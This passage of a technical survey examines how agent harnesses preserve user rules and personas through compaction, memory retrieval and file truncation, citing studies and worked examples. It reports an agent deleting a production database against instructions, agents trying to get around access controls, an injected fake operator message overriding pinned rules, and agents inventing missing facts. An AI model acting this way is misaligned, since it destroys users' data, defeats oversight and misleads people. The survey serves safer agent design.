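On SafetyMed, both TypeCompact and truncation, which cuts off the end of the text, beat the Sonnet summary. On the retail tasks, TypeCompact beat even the full policy. The smallest model gained the most, perhaps because it could find the relevant rules more easily. The comparison between TypeCompact and truncation is uneven because TypeCompact kept 1,136 of the policy's 1,338 tokens, while truncation kept only 669.

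The airline tasks are a fairer test, because TypeCompact used slightly fewer tokens than truncation (647 against 718) and still scored 11 points higher. It scored lower than the full policy, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

### One conversation under each method

Suppose the father's photo agent is about to compact a long session. Its context contains the five items below, along with thousands of file names. The table shows how each method would probably treat the five items.

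| Item in the context | Constraint Pinning | Extractor | TypeCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father's rule "ask before deleting anything" | Copies it word for word | Lists it in its own words | Keeps it unchanged |
| His remark that the Lisbon album has the only copies of the wedding pictures | Finds no explicit rule to copy | Probably skips it as background | Keeps it if the classifier recognises the danger |
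| "Never rename the scans", in a file that the agent opened | Copies it if the harness treats it as a rule | Does not read it | Keeps it if the classifier is confident enough |
| His wish to have dates at the start of file names | Copies it if the harness treats it as a rule | Lists it | Shortens it |
| The agent's note that it found 312 duplicates | Leaves it to the summary | Leaves it to the summary | Reduces it to a placeholder |

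An ordinary summary might read, "Tidying the photo folder. Found 312 duplicates. Next step: remove them." With the first two methods, the father's rule would appear alongside that plan, and with TypeCompact it would stay among the protected lines, so the agent should ask before it deletes anything. But if the remark about Lisbon is missing, the agent may ask to delete the album without mentioning that it holds the only copies, and the father may say yes.

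### The minimum safe budget

Protected text still has to fit into the context window. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, defines the available space as follows:

available space = context window − fixed content − space reserved for the reply

The fixed content includes the system prompt, the tool definitions and the latest request. Let *B* be the available space, *P* the length of the protected text and *S* the length of everything else that remains after compaction. The result fits only if

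*P* + *S* ≤ *B*

The harness can shrink *S* to zero but cannot shorten *P*, so *P* is the smallest budget that keeps every protected line. Zerhoudi and colleagues call this the minimum safe budget. If *P* exceeds *B*, the harness must drop a protected line, find more space, split the task or stop.

Rules alone will rarely fill a large window. A thousand rules of 47 tokens each take up 47,000 tokens, less than 5% of a million-token window. A product's own limits are more likely to cause trouble. OpenClaw's 1,800-character limit on reinserted text, for example, leaves room for only nine rules of that length.

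TypeCompact never had to stop in the main test at half length. Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested it on the 1.4% of instruction files in which constraints and procedures made up more than 40% of the content. TypeCompact stopped on 28% of those, or about four in every thousand files overall. Without the final check, the same files seemed to have kept every rule but had lost an average of 57% of their rules.

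TypeCompact should stop more often at stronger compression. It is supposed to keep procedures unchanged, but it kept only 71% of them at a quarter of the original length and 47% at a tenth. In some cases, it apparently returned shortened files when its algorithm calls for it to stop.

Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases designed to strain the context limit. With ordinary pinning, the harness called the model with some rules missing in 25 of them and gave no warning. When the harness first checked that all the relevant rules fitted, it stopped in those 25 cases and never called the model with an incomplete set. When it had to restore every rule, relevant or not, it stopped in all 48.

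Those cases do not show how often overload happens. Santos-Grueiro examined recorded sessions from two agent frameworks, and the history never filled more than about 11% of the space available for it. Still, the check adds little overhead and prevents a failure that the user could not otherwise notice.

### Why protected rules can still fail

Some rules are phrased as plain statements. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "never" or "must", but an agent that loses it may recommend a dangerous drug. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. A classifier based on GPT-5.4 mini recognised all the commands but only 62% of the plain statements, and a search for typical rule wording recognised none of the statements. Plain statements made up about half of 564 safety sentences from official drug labels.

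Their preferred classifier, SafetyMargin, checks whether removing a line would make some action unsafe. It raised recognition of plain statements to 90% but lowered recognition of the other forms by 4 to 10 percentage points. At 90%, the chance of recognising all ten in a set of ten such statements is only about 35% if the errors are independent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). SafetyMargin missed nine items in SafetyMed, and TypeCompact then failed to preserve them.

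Keeping instructions out of the summary can also preserve a rule that the user has withdrawn. Wang and colleagues' extractor only adds to its list, so the list may contain both a permission and the ban that later replaced it. If the extractor misses the ban, the list keeps the outdated permission without the ban, as a faulty summary might.

It is hard to let users change pinned rules without letting attackers do the same. When Chen inserted a fake operator message saying that a new policy replaced the pinned one, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labeling the pinned rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override reduced violations only to 10%, and might also make the agent ignore a genuine change. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules that doesn't rely on the text the model reads. For the father, this could be a settings page where he edits the list himself.

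Instruction files also tend to grow through small additions, according to evidence cited in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents. Its author knows of no study that checks whether old lessons are still necessary after the model changes. In Chen's test, a pinned rule still prevented every violation when 15 unrelated rules accompanied it. But *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found an average of 24 candidate instructions per snapshot of an agent's instruction files, so 15 rules is not a demanding test.

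An agent can also disobey a rule that has survived intact, as happened in the 13 remaining inbox failures. Losing a rule does not always cause harm, either. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 trials with five models, and the rule was missing or damaged in 20. None of the 90 produced an unsafe action, possibly because the tool descriptions still contained hints about what was allowed.

### Enforcing rules outside the prompt

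Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls reliance on written instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. One example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Baracaldo argues that text in a prompt can guide a model but cannot guarantee what it does. If a rule is precise enough, software should enforce it.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation, which describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic recommends permission settings for blocking particular tools, commands or files, and CLAUDE.md for things like code style. It recommends a hook for anything that must happen at a fixed point, such as before every commit.

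A hook is a command or other check that the harness runs at a set moment. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) describes one kind that runs just before each tool call, while the agent waits, and can block the call. In the photo folder, such a hook could hold every delete command for the father's approval, even if compaction had removed his rule.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites ContextCov, which raised compliance with written instructions from 67.0% to 88.3% by turning them into executable checks. But according to *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), only about 4% to 16% of the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md have a built-in control that enforces them, and neither the file nor the agent shows which rules those are.

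A hook also catches only the actions its author anticipated. If it checks only for the usual delete command, an agent could still erase the pictures with a short Python script. *ActPlane* (2026) proposes enforcing rules in the operating system, which can intercept the deletion itself, whatever program requests it.

Other rules require judgement. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found instructions not to write trivial tests and not to nitpick in code reviews. A permission setting cannot distinguish a trivial test from a useful one. Baracaldo similarly argues that software can block a list of forbidden words, but only another fallible model can judge whether a reply is too flattering.

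An instruction can be easy to enforce even when compliance is hard to verify afterwards. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* gives the example of telling an agent to "run the linter", a program that checks code for mistakes. The finished files do not show whether the agent ran it, but a hook can run it automatically after each edit.

Rules with conditions or exceptions are harder to enforce in software. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a ban on deleting release files unless a verification succeeds. Software can enforce this ban if it has a reliable record of the verification result. If the agent has to judge from a long log whether the verification succeeded, it needs the rule in its context. Rules can also conflict. Baracaldo describes a ban on sending email that would stop an agent from alerting an emergency contact.

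Even a rule that software enforces should stay in the prompt. Baracaldo warns that an ordinary error, such as a missing file, can lead an agent to try to get around access controls. An agent blocked from deleting pictures without explanation might do the same, but if "ask before deleting anything" is still in its prompt, it can ask the father instead.

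## Memory stored outside the window and fetched on demand

Pinned rules take up part of the context window in every call, while text on disk takes up none until something loads it. According to Nous Research, Hermes always loads about 1,300 tokens of memory but keeps every past conversation in a searchable database. A rule stored outside the window is safe from truncation and compaction, but it can't affect an action until it is loaded into the window.

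### How a stored note reaches the prompt

Suppose the father tells his photo agent that the Lisbon album has the only copies of the wedding pictures. The remark can influence a session next month only if five steps succeed:

1. The agent, or a program that reviews the conversation later, writes the remark down as a note.
2. Search software indexes the note by recording its words or a numerical representation of its meaning.
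3. Something starts a search, such as a question from the user, a decision by the agent or a routine in the harness.
4. The software ranks the stored notes against the search query and returns the best matches.
5. The harness inserts those matches into the context window before the model acts.

The process can fail at the first step, when the agent should save the memory. According to Nous Research, the most common complaint about memory is that an agent promises to remember something and then has no record of it in the next session. In most of these cases, the model wrote the promise without calling the memory tool, so nothing was saved to the file. Small models often do this.

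Ranking usually works in one of two ways. Keyword search, often with a formula called BM25, scores a note by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a model to turn the query and each note into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and compares their directions:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A dense retriever can match "marriage photos" with the note about wedding pictures, which a keyword search would miss because the two share no words. Both methods measure how closely a note resembles the query, which may have little to do with how much harm omitting the note would cause.

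### From MemGPT to current products

The idea of moving text in and out of the window goes back to MemGPT, a 2023 design by Packer and colleagues that borrowed paging from operating systems. Paging lets a computer run programs that need more memory than it has, by keeping the blocks in use in fast memory and the rest on disk. MemGPT similarly moves text between a working set in the window and an external store, as Barbaste and colleagues describe it.

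When a program needs a block that is on disk, the hardware detects that the block is missing and the operating system fetches it. The comparison fails here because a language model gets no equivalent signal when a note it needs is missing from its window.

Current products differ in how they decide when to look up stored memory. In Claude Code, the agent reads the one-line entries in its index, `MEMORY.md`, and decides from them whether to open a topic file such as `feedback_testing.md`. Anthropic has the agent save four kinds of notes: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approved approaches, project decisions, and where to find outside information.

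Hermes gives the agent a keyword search over past sessions. A search takes about 20 milliseconds, needs no model call and returns the original messages, so the agent sees a rule in the user's own words. Nous Research recommends the search for questions such as whether the user discussed a topic last week, and recommends keeping critical facts in the always-loaded files. It notes that an agent rarely searches while a session is running. A Telegram chat can continue as a single session for weeks, so Nous Research advises users to start a new session when they finish a task or change the subject.

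OpenClaw can run a sub-agent, limited to memory tools, that searches memory before the main agent replies. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Active memory* justifies this on the grounds that most memory systems depend on the main agent to decide when to search, or on the user to ask. According to the OpenClaw documentation, the sub-agent returns nothing when the match is weak. Otherwise, the harness inserts a short text before the user's message and marks it as untrusted.

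This search delays the reply. Barbaste and colleagues described it in July as running immediately before the main reply. Since then, OpenClaw has changed the default so that the search runs only when a message asks about the past and a simpler, rule-based lookup has found no strong match. Operators can restore the earlier behaviour with the `always` setting.

Barbaste and colleagues also found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied used dense retrieval as the main basis of its memory. That may no longer be true of OpenClaw, whose documentation lists OpenAI's embeddings (the lists of numbers used in dense retrieval) as the default for memory search.

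### Who writes the notes and who checks them

An agent can retrieve a rule only if someone has recorded it correctly. The four products below divide that work differently.

| Product | Who writes lasting memory | Who checks it first |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A background process extracts notes from past sessions, and an internal sub-agent merges them | Nobody outside the process, though users can inspect the files |
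| Gemini CLI | A background agent drafts changes from past sessions; the main agent can also edit memory files directly | The user approves each background draft |
| Hermes | The agent, during a session and in a background review after a turn | By default, the user approves only the background review's changes to existing notes and its removals; an optional setting requires approval for everything |
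| OpenClaw | The agent or the operator | Automatic rules based on where the text came from |

Codex and Gemini CLI leave background memory off by default, according to OpenAI's *Memories* and Google's *Auto Memory*. In Hermes, the agent saves notes freely from the start.

Codex's merging sub-agent has no network access and does not ask for approval. Codex then ranks the finished memories partly by how often sessions use them. That ranking suits a build command used every day but could place a prohibition that matters twice a year too low. Barbaste and colleagues did not test this risk.

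Gemini CLI's review inbox lets the user reject false notes, but it shows only notes that the background agent has drafted. The agent considers only sessions that have at least ten user messages and have been idle for three hours, and it drafts a note only when the evidence is strong. If the father stated his deletion rule once, in a chat of four messages, the rule would never reach the inbox, and he would have to ask the main agent to save it.

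An agent that edits its own notes can also damage them. Hermes used to have an action that replaced a whole memory entry. Models tried to use it to swap one phrase for another and erased the other facts in the entry, so Nous Research removed it. The current action changes only the matching phrase.

OpenClaw's checks are meant to keep outsiders' text out of lasting memory. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* explains that when the agent saves notes before compaction, the harness gives the whole file the trust level of its least trusted source. If the father's rule and a line from an unknown web page end up in the same file, neither can be promoted to lasting memory. A rule he writes into the file by hand remains eligible. The harness also marks text recalled from memory so that the agent doesn't save it again as a new fact.

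### Why a rule is harder to look up than a fact

An agent that needs the address of a test server cannot connect without it, so the gap itself prompts a search. An agent that lacks a prohibition can finish its task without noticing that anything is missing. The difficulty can be put as an argument:

1. A stored rule can affect an action only if something fetches it before the agent acts.
2. A search starts when the request or the agent's work reveals a need for stored information.
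3. An agent can often take a forbidden action without needing any stored information.
4. The agent may therefore take that action before any search has started.

To look for the rule on purpose, the agent would already have to suspect that it exists.

The rule "never modify production schema without a migration file", from Zerhoudi and colleagues, is a good test. A schema is the layout of a database's tables, and a migration file records a change to that layout so that others can review or repeat it. Suppose a team keeps this rule in a topic file about databases, and a user asks the agent to fix the order of names on a customer page. The agent finds that the names sort badly because the database has no separate column for surnames, so it connects to the production database and adds one with a single command.

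The user's request doesn't mention a schema or a migration, so a keyword search on it would not find the rule, and a dense search would probably rank notes about the customer page above the rule. A search for "changing tables in production" would probably find the rule immediately. But the agent learned in training how to add a column, so it has no reason to look anything up.

The argument's most questionable assumption is that only a need for information starts a search, since harnesses have other ways to bring a rule into the window.

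An always-loaded index could contain the line "Database rules: read before changing tables". This helps if the agent recognizes that adding its new column means changing a table. But the rule is only eight words long, about the same as the pointer, so the team could put the rule in the index and avoid the lookup.

When instructions load by file path, the agent doesn't have to decide to load them. Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Hermes load a folder's instruction file when the agent works in that folder, much as Claude Code does. In the example, the harness would load the rule if the agent opened a table definition in the database folder. But the agent sends its command straight to the server without opening any file in that folder, so the rule doesn't load. Claude Code users can check for such gaps with a hook that logs which instruction files load,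 when and why.

Scope tags list the topics a rule applies to, wherever the rule is stored. Zerhoudi and colleagues store the schema rule under "Database" but tag it for every topic in the project, because any task might involve the database. Their method, TypeDecompose, uses these tags to split a large collection of notes into parts, copying each rule into every part that contains something the rule covers.

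They tested this on 200 sets of instruction files. Splitting by section heading separated at least one rule from material it governed in 40% of the sets, and splitting by length did so in 93%. TypeDecompose never did, which its design guarantees if the tags are correct. The copies lengthened the text by 14.5% on average. Most sets needed no copies, but the worst more than tripled in length.

Tagging still requires someone to predict where a rule will matter. If the team had tagged the schema rule only for database work and the harness had classified the request as page design, the rule would not have loaded. A rule tagged for every topic loads with every task, so it might as well be in the instruction file.

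Searching before each reply also means the agent doesn't have to decide whether to search, but the search may come too early. OpenClaw's default setting would skip it here because the user isn't asking about the past. Even with the `always` setting, the sub-agent searches before the main agent starts work, before anyone has thought of adding a column. OpenClaw describes the feature as a poor fit for automation.

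A harness could instead search just before each tool call, using the command as the query. The command to add a column names a table and a production server, so it has much more in common with the rule than the user's request does. At Hermes's speed of 20 milliseconds per keyword search, searching before each of 100 tool calls would add about two seconds. A hook that recognises the command could also block it, which would be safer than showing the model the rule and relying on it to comply.

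Retrieval can therefore deliver a prohibition if the action or the affected file triggers the lookup. If the agent would have to decide to search for a rule, the rule belongs in a file that always loads. OpenAI similarly tells teams using Codex to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md and not to treat memories "as the only source for rules that must always apply". Khatri compared notes fetched on demand with an always-loaded file but counted solved tasks rather than broken rules, so the results don't show which method makes agents follow rules more reliably.

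### TypeRetrieve and its comparison

Zerhoudi and colleagues also used scope tags to build a search method, TypeRetrieve. It first returns every rule whose tags match the query's topics, then fills the remaining places with the notes most similar to the query.

They mixed 33 passages from a shop's customer-service policy with 1,000 scientific documents. A classifier labelled 22 of the passages as rules. The researchers wrote 50 queries, and an average of 12 rules applied to each. The table shows the share of applicable rules that each method returned within its first 5, 20 or 50 results.

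| Method | 5 results | 20 results | 50 results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 32% | 43% | 49% |
| Dense retriever | 34% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini choosing from 100 candidates | 34% | 64% | 70% |
| Sonnet 4.6 choosing from 100 candidates | 34% | 61% | 73% |
| TypeRetrieve with the dense retriever | 40% | 96% | 100% |

Five results have room for only about 42% of 12 rules, so the low scores in that column say little about the methods.

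The paper's abstract says TypeRetrieve found 100% of the applicable rules, compared with 73% for Sonnet, the best result for a language model. It omits the plain dense retriever, which found 91% without a language model to choose among the results. TypeRetrieve's lead is 27 percentage points over Sonnet but 9 over the dense retriever. When 12 rules applied to a query, the dense retriever missed about one and Sonnet about three. Sonnet chose from the dense retriever's top 100 results, so its candidates included at least 91% of the applicable rules, but it left out many of them.

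TypeRetrieve's perfect score follows from the test's design. The researchers counted a rule as applicable when its topic tag matched a tag on the query, and TypeRetrieve used the same tags to select rules. It had 50 places for only 22 rules, so it could not miss an applicable rule. The result shows that the method works when the tags are correct, but not how well software would tag a new request. For the customer page, the tagger would have to foresee that a sorting problem might lead to a schema change.

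This policy did not need retrieval either. Its full text is 1,338 tokens long, about a fifth of the 6,741 tokens Sonnet used on average to answer each query, so loading all of it would have taken fewer tokens and left nothing out.

### Saving the whole history

Even a complete record may not help an agent that has no reason to open it. Salle and colleagues tested a version of compaction that saved the full message history, including every tool result, to a file and gave the file's location in the summary. In principle, the agent could recover anything the summary left out.

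The saved history brought no measurable gain. With compaction at 160,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on PaperBench as they did with ordinary summaries, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The size of that fall is uncertain because the test used only three research papers, with two planned runs each. On ProgramBench, the method made no clear difference for any model.

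These scores don't show how often the agents opened the file or whether they recovered any rules from it. The file might have added little because the agents' code was already on disk, so they could recover most of their progress without the old conversation. Its length might also have limited its use. An agent that read a 160,000-token history from start to finish would fill its context to the threshold again and trigger another compaction. It would have to search for particular passages instead, and an agent that had lost the ban on internet access would have no obvious reason to search for it.

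ProgramBench's three rules were in the first user message, so the agent could have restored them by reading the first few lines of the earliest saved history. A harness can copy that message back into the context window after every compaction, so the agent doesn't have to decide to look it up.

### Notes that agents ignore

A successful search doesn't guarantee that the agent will use what it finds. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured retrieval and use separately. In its hardest tasks, the retrieved text contained the correct, most recent value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. It ignored the value in the other 45%, and better retrieval barely changed this rate. In tasks that involved several facts, agents that received a clean, complete transcript also ignored up to half of them.

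A memory system's search score can therefore greatly overstate its value. If a retriever found the right note 91% of the time and the agent acted on 55% of the notes it received, the agent would act correctly in about half of cases (0.91 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50). This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different experiments. Both rates assume that a search takes place. The 55% was measured on facts, and an agent might treat a retrieved prohibition differently.

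### Notes that are out of date

An agent can also rely too much on a note. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that has stored the user's usual airline. The user changes airlines, but the assistant books with the old one, even though the current conversation contains the right answer.

Better ranking does not solve this problem. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated note can remain highly relevant to the query. A note about the old airline is as relevant to a flight booking as a note about the new one, so a similarity search may return both or only the old one.

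*When Does Memory Help?* planted outdated records in several kinds of memory system. Its measure of harm rose by 0.25 for a hybrid system, the only increase that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In another system, the measure rose by 0.20 when a language model extracted the notes and by no more than 0.05 when fixed text patterns did. The model accepted corrupted records that the patterns rejected. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects in this pilot.

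Some changes are hard to notice because nobody says that an old note is wrong. If a user mentions moving from Berlin to Oslo, a note about their regular gym is probably out of date too, even though the message doesn't mention a gym. *PACMI* describes such indirect updates as especially difficult for agents. *STALE* (2026) uses 400 synthetic cases to test whether agents recognise that a memory is no longer valid.

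Both papers also propose remedies. *STALE*'s system, CUPMEM, explicitly checks whether a memory is outdated and archives it if so. *PACMI* records which notes depend on which evidence, so that a change to one can cast doubt on the others. Both keep the old information instead of deleting it, because a user may still ask which gym they went to in Berlin.

Claude Code takes the simpler approach of adding the time of the last write to notes that begin with a block of metadata. A date helps with facts that expire, but it is a poor guide to whether a standing instruction still applies, since a two-year-old rule such as "ask before deleting anything" may still be valid and a permission granted yesterday may already have ended.

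An outdated permission can lead to a deletion, which is worse than the unnecessary question an outdated prohibition usually causes. If the father's agent finds an old note saying it may remove duplicates freely, it should confirm that with him before changing the Lisbon album, even if the search ranks the note highly.

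## How agents act on an incomplete description of themselves

An agent's self-description is everything in its context about its identity, role, rules and past. It is incomplete if it lacks something the operator meant the agent to have, or if part of it is no longer true. The agent then has to act on whatever is left.

### Four kinds of incompleteness

Suppose an agent called Rosa handles email for Ines, an architect. Rosa's identity file begins, "Share Ines's calendar with anyone who asks." After several pages about tone and filing, it ends, "Never share the calendar with people outside the firm." Rosa could receive an incomplete copy of this file in four ways.

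| Kind of gap | What the agent receives | What the text shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part, with a marker | The opening and a note that the file continues on disk | There is more to read |
| Missing part, no marker | The file without its page on invoices | Nothing about invoices, and no sign of a gap |
| Outdated part | The name of a bookkeeper who left in May | A clear instruction that is now wrong |
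| Permission without its exception | The opening line but not the last one | A clear permission that is too broad |

A stranger emails to ask which weeks Ines will be away. An agent that has the whole file should refuse. If it has only the opening, it would probably send the dates, and it would appear in a log to be following its instructions. Having part of the file can therefore be worse than having none, because an agent with no file would have no permission to rely on and might ask Ines first.

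*Is this machine playing?* (2026) prints a real SOUL.md with the same weakness. Near the end, the file instructs the agent to update the files that serve as its memory, and the last line makes SOUL.md read-only. If a harness dropped that line, the remaining instruction would look like permission to edit SOUL.md.

A writer can avoid this by putting the exception in the same sentence as the permission. "Share Ines's calendar with colleagues only" is hard to cut down to the permission alone.

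### Whether an agent can notice a silent cut

There is a simple argument that an agent cannot notice a cut that the harness doesn't mark:

1. The agent has only the text that the harness loaded.
2. The remaining text reads as a complete description.
3. Nothing else in the context window shows that anything is missing.
4. The agent therefore treats the description as complete and acts with its usual confidence.

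The first premise is true when the session starts, but an agent with file tools can open the full file on disk, though it needs a reason to do so. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites a finding by Petrova and colleagues that agents rarely request the rest of an overlong tool response.

Agents can often recover missing text when that is their task. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran 88 trials in which a model had to reconstruct a missing result by choosing which earlier results to read. The model succeeded in 69 trials, always with the minimum number of reads, and stopped too early in the other 19.

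Whether an agent can tell that its file was cut depends on where the cut falls. A character limit can stop a file in the middle of a sentence, which suggests that text is missing. A cut at the end of a line leaves no such clue, and a cut in the middle of the file leaves the original ending in place. A broken reference can also reveal a gap, for example if the opening says "see the exceptions below" and no exceptions follow.

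Models are poor at finding omissions even when they have the original text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The best model averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that penalises both missed omissions and false reports. No model scored above 40% on code changes. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of them.

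Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no keys for the model's query to match. Marking the gaps with placeholders raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation.

These models are now old, but later work on medical notes found a similar weakness. *One note in three* (2026) reports how well models can tell faulty notes from sound ones by checking them against the consultation transcript. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content.

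An agent with a shortened identity file has no original to compare it with, which makes omissions harder to detect. But the agent only needs to notice that something is missing, which is easier than listing the missing lines.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that a model checking medical notes cannot insert placeholders, because it would first have to know where the gaps are. A harness that truncates a file has this information, because it made the cut. A maintainer could also write at the top of the file, "The last line of this file is END." If the END line were cut off, the agent could then notice that it was missing, though it might still overlook this.

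The third premise is false when the harness leaves a marker or warning, as OpenClaw does for shortened and missing files. *TurnCost* (2026) examined recorded coding sessions in which the harness had cut long tool output. Explicit guidance on recovering the missing text appeared to help, but the sessions don't show whether the agents recovered the right content.

An agent with an incomplete description of itself will not necessarily act with its usual confidence. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault. Telling the models to check each result did not improve detection.

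Agents can therefore notice some unannounced faults, but much less reliably than announced ones. A wrong value may also conflict with something else in the context, whereas Rosa's missing last line conflicts with nothing. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that an agent will often fail to notice an unannounced cut.

### When the persona disappears from the prompt

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports the closest controlled test of a missing self-description. The test followed an accident with Paul, a personal agent that ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5. Paul received regular "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt an agent to check for work. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, Paul's user greeted it on Discord. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could message the user there.

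Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona. But the failure never appeared in 46 tests that kept the persona in the system prompt throughout, including a replay of the original conversation.

The cause was in the harness, which added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a logged example, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact.

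Fraile Navarro then reproduced this deliberately. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the Discord channel, or included the heartbeat acknowledgement in its reply to the user.

| Persona in the system prompt | Before the user's message | Sessions with a failure |
|---|---|---:|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 |
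| On the first turn, then restored for the user's message | Heartbeats | 0 of 10 |

All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, so one heartbeat was enough to cause the failure. The agent still recovered in all ten sessions where the restored prompt left out the explicit Discord setting, so its confusion about Discord probably didn't come from losing the channel information in the missing text.

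Some agents seemed normal even though the persona was gone. When the user's message did not mention Paul by name, none of ten agents treated Paul as someone else. But when asked directly who they were, all ten said they were Claude.

The same thing happened after apparent recoveries. In the main experiment, contradicting the agent restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro asked 18 recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", and only one answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that still had the persona in the prompt did. These counts use categories that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed, but the original categories also gave a large difference, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

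In another test, the conversation was full of references to the persona before the harness dropped the persona. None of the 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro concludes that conversation can sustain a persona for a while. That may be right, but the test counted only visible failures, so some of these agents might also have called themselves Claude if asked.

The study covers one model and one harness. OpenClaw now supplies the persona on every turn by default. Other harnesses can have similar problems, and Anthropic's documentation on resuming Claude Code sessions has an entry for settings that users must pass again.

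The experiment also removed the whole persona at once, so it doesn't show how an agent acts on half of one. A direct test would send the stranger's email to the same agent with Rosa's full file, a truncated file with a marker at the cut, a truncated file without a marker, and no file. No controlled experiment appears to have tested an identity file this way. The closest are studies of rules lost in compaction, but they remove a rule from a conversation, not the end of a file.

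### Drift when nothing is missing

An agent's manner can also change even when its instructions are complete. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines persona drift as a gradual departure from an assigned role, and cites Li and colleagues, who found it within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation gets longer.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in 57 real coding sessions from Claude Code and Codex. The researchers copied the context at various points, added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. After the real session, a model that normally said it had no preferences might answer "Python".

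With one long session as context, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual assistant style on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift was present at the first checkpoint and did not grow afterwards, which a gradual loss of attention would not easily explain. Summarising the conversation had little effect on the drift, with an average change of 0.03 points across 169 compactions.

The size of the effect is uncertain. It averaged 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, and scores from five judging models differed even on its direction. Answers to direct questions about identity hardly changed. The effect also varied widely between models in a September 2026 extension, which found a shift of 1.20 points for Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

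A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual style in nearly every model. But on tests of output format, an unrelated text with the same structure worked just as well, so the reminder may not have acted on the persona specifically.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used models' internal activity to measure how far they drifted from their usual persona in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models drifted far in conversations about therapy and philosophy but only slightly in coding. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Ding and colleagues, who studied much longer sessions and scored the wording of replies.

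An operator therefore can't reliably tell from an agent's tone whether the harness has cut the identity file. The Paul experiment shows that even a normal tone is poor evidence that the file is complete.

Asking an agent how it would behave is not a reliable check either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of 0.04 between models' predictions of their own behaviour and what they did in nine evaluations. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" were just as accurate, at 0.28. An agent's answer to "Would you share this calendar?" may therefore reflect how assistants usually behave more than what its own file permits.

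*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found that a model can follow a rule without being able to state it accurately. Training a model to avoid certain ingredients raised compliance from 4% to 90%, while its score for stating the restrictions fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Those rules came from training, whereas an agent can quote text that is in its context window, so asking for the last line of the file, as with Codex, is still a useful check.

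### What fills the gap

The best-documented way that agents fill in for missing text is by falling back on defaults from training. Without the persona, Paul's model called itself Claude, the identity it had learned in training. Defaults can also be protective, as when models that have lost a safety rule follow it anyway. They are little help when the missing text is a preference that only the operator could have supplied, such as who may see Ines's calendar.

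*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a related view, that the assistant is itself an underspecified character and patterns from training fill in whatever its description leaves open. This would happen even with a complete identity file, but truncating the file leaves more to fill in.

An agent can also infer its role from its current task. After heartbeats, one agent in Fraile Navarro's study treated the user's message as a conversation between the user and Paul, "not for me", and replied with the heartbeat acknowledgement. The inference was reasonable because the system prompt no longer mentioned Paul and the history contained mostly automatic checks.

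Third, an agent may invent the missing information. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied agents whose searches returned no rows because they had used a term that the database did not recognise. Most of the 94 answers that followed were cautious, but one model invented a figure in eight of its runs, such as 5 to 7 million engineers working at US companies. Eleven agents retried the search with other terms, and none recovered any data.

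These were gaps in search results, so they show only that agents sometimes invent missing facts, not how often they invent missing rules. Mehrotra and colleagues measured the effect of a gap more precisely. When four models lacked an earlier result they needed, they answered correctly 11.3% of the time. Supplying the result raised this to 100%, while supplying an irrelevant value of the same length lowered it to 0%. Restoring the missing text had also worked for Paul.

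### Agents that edit their own identity files

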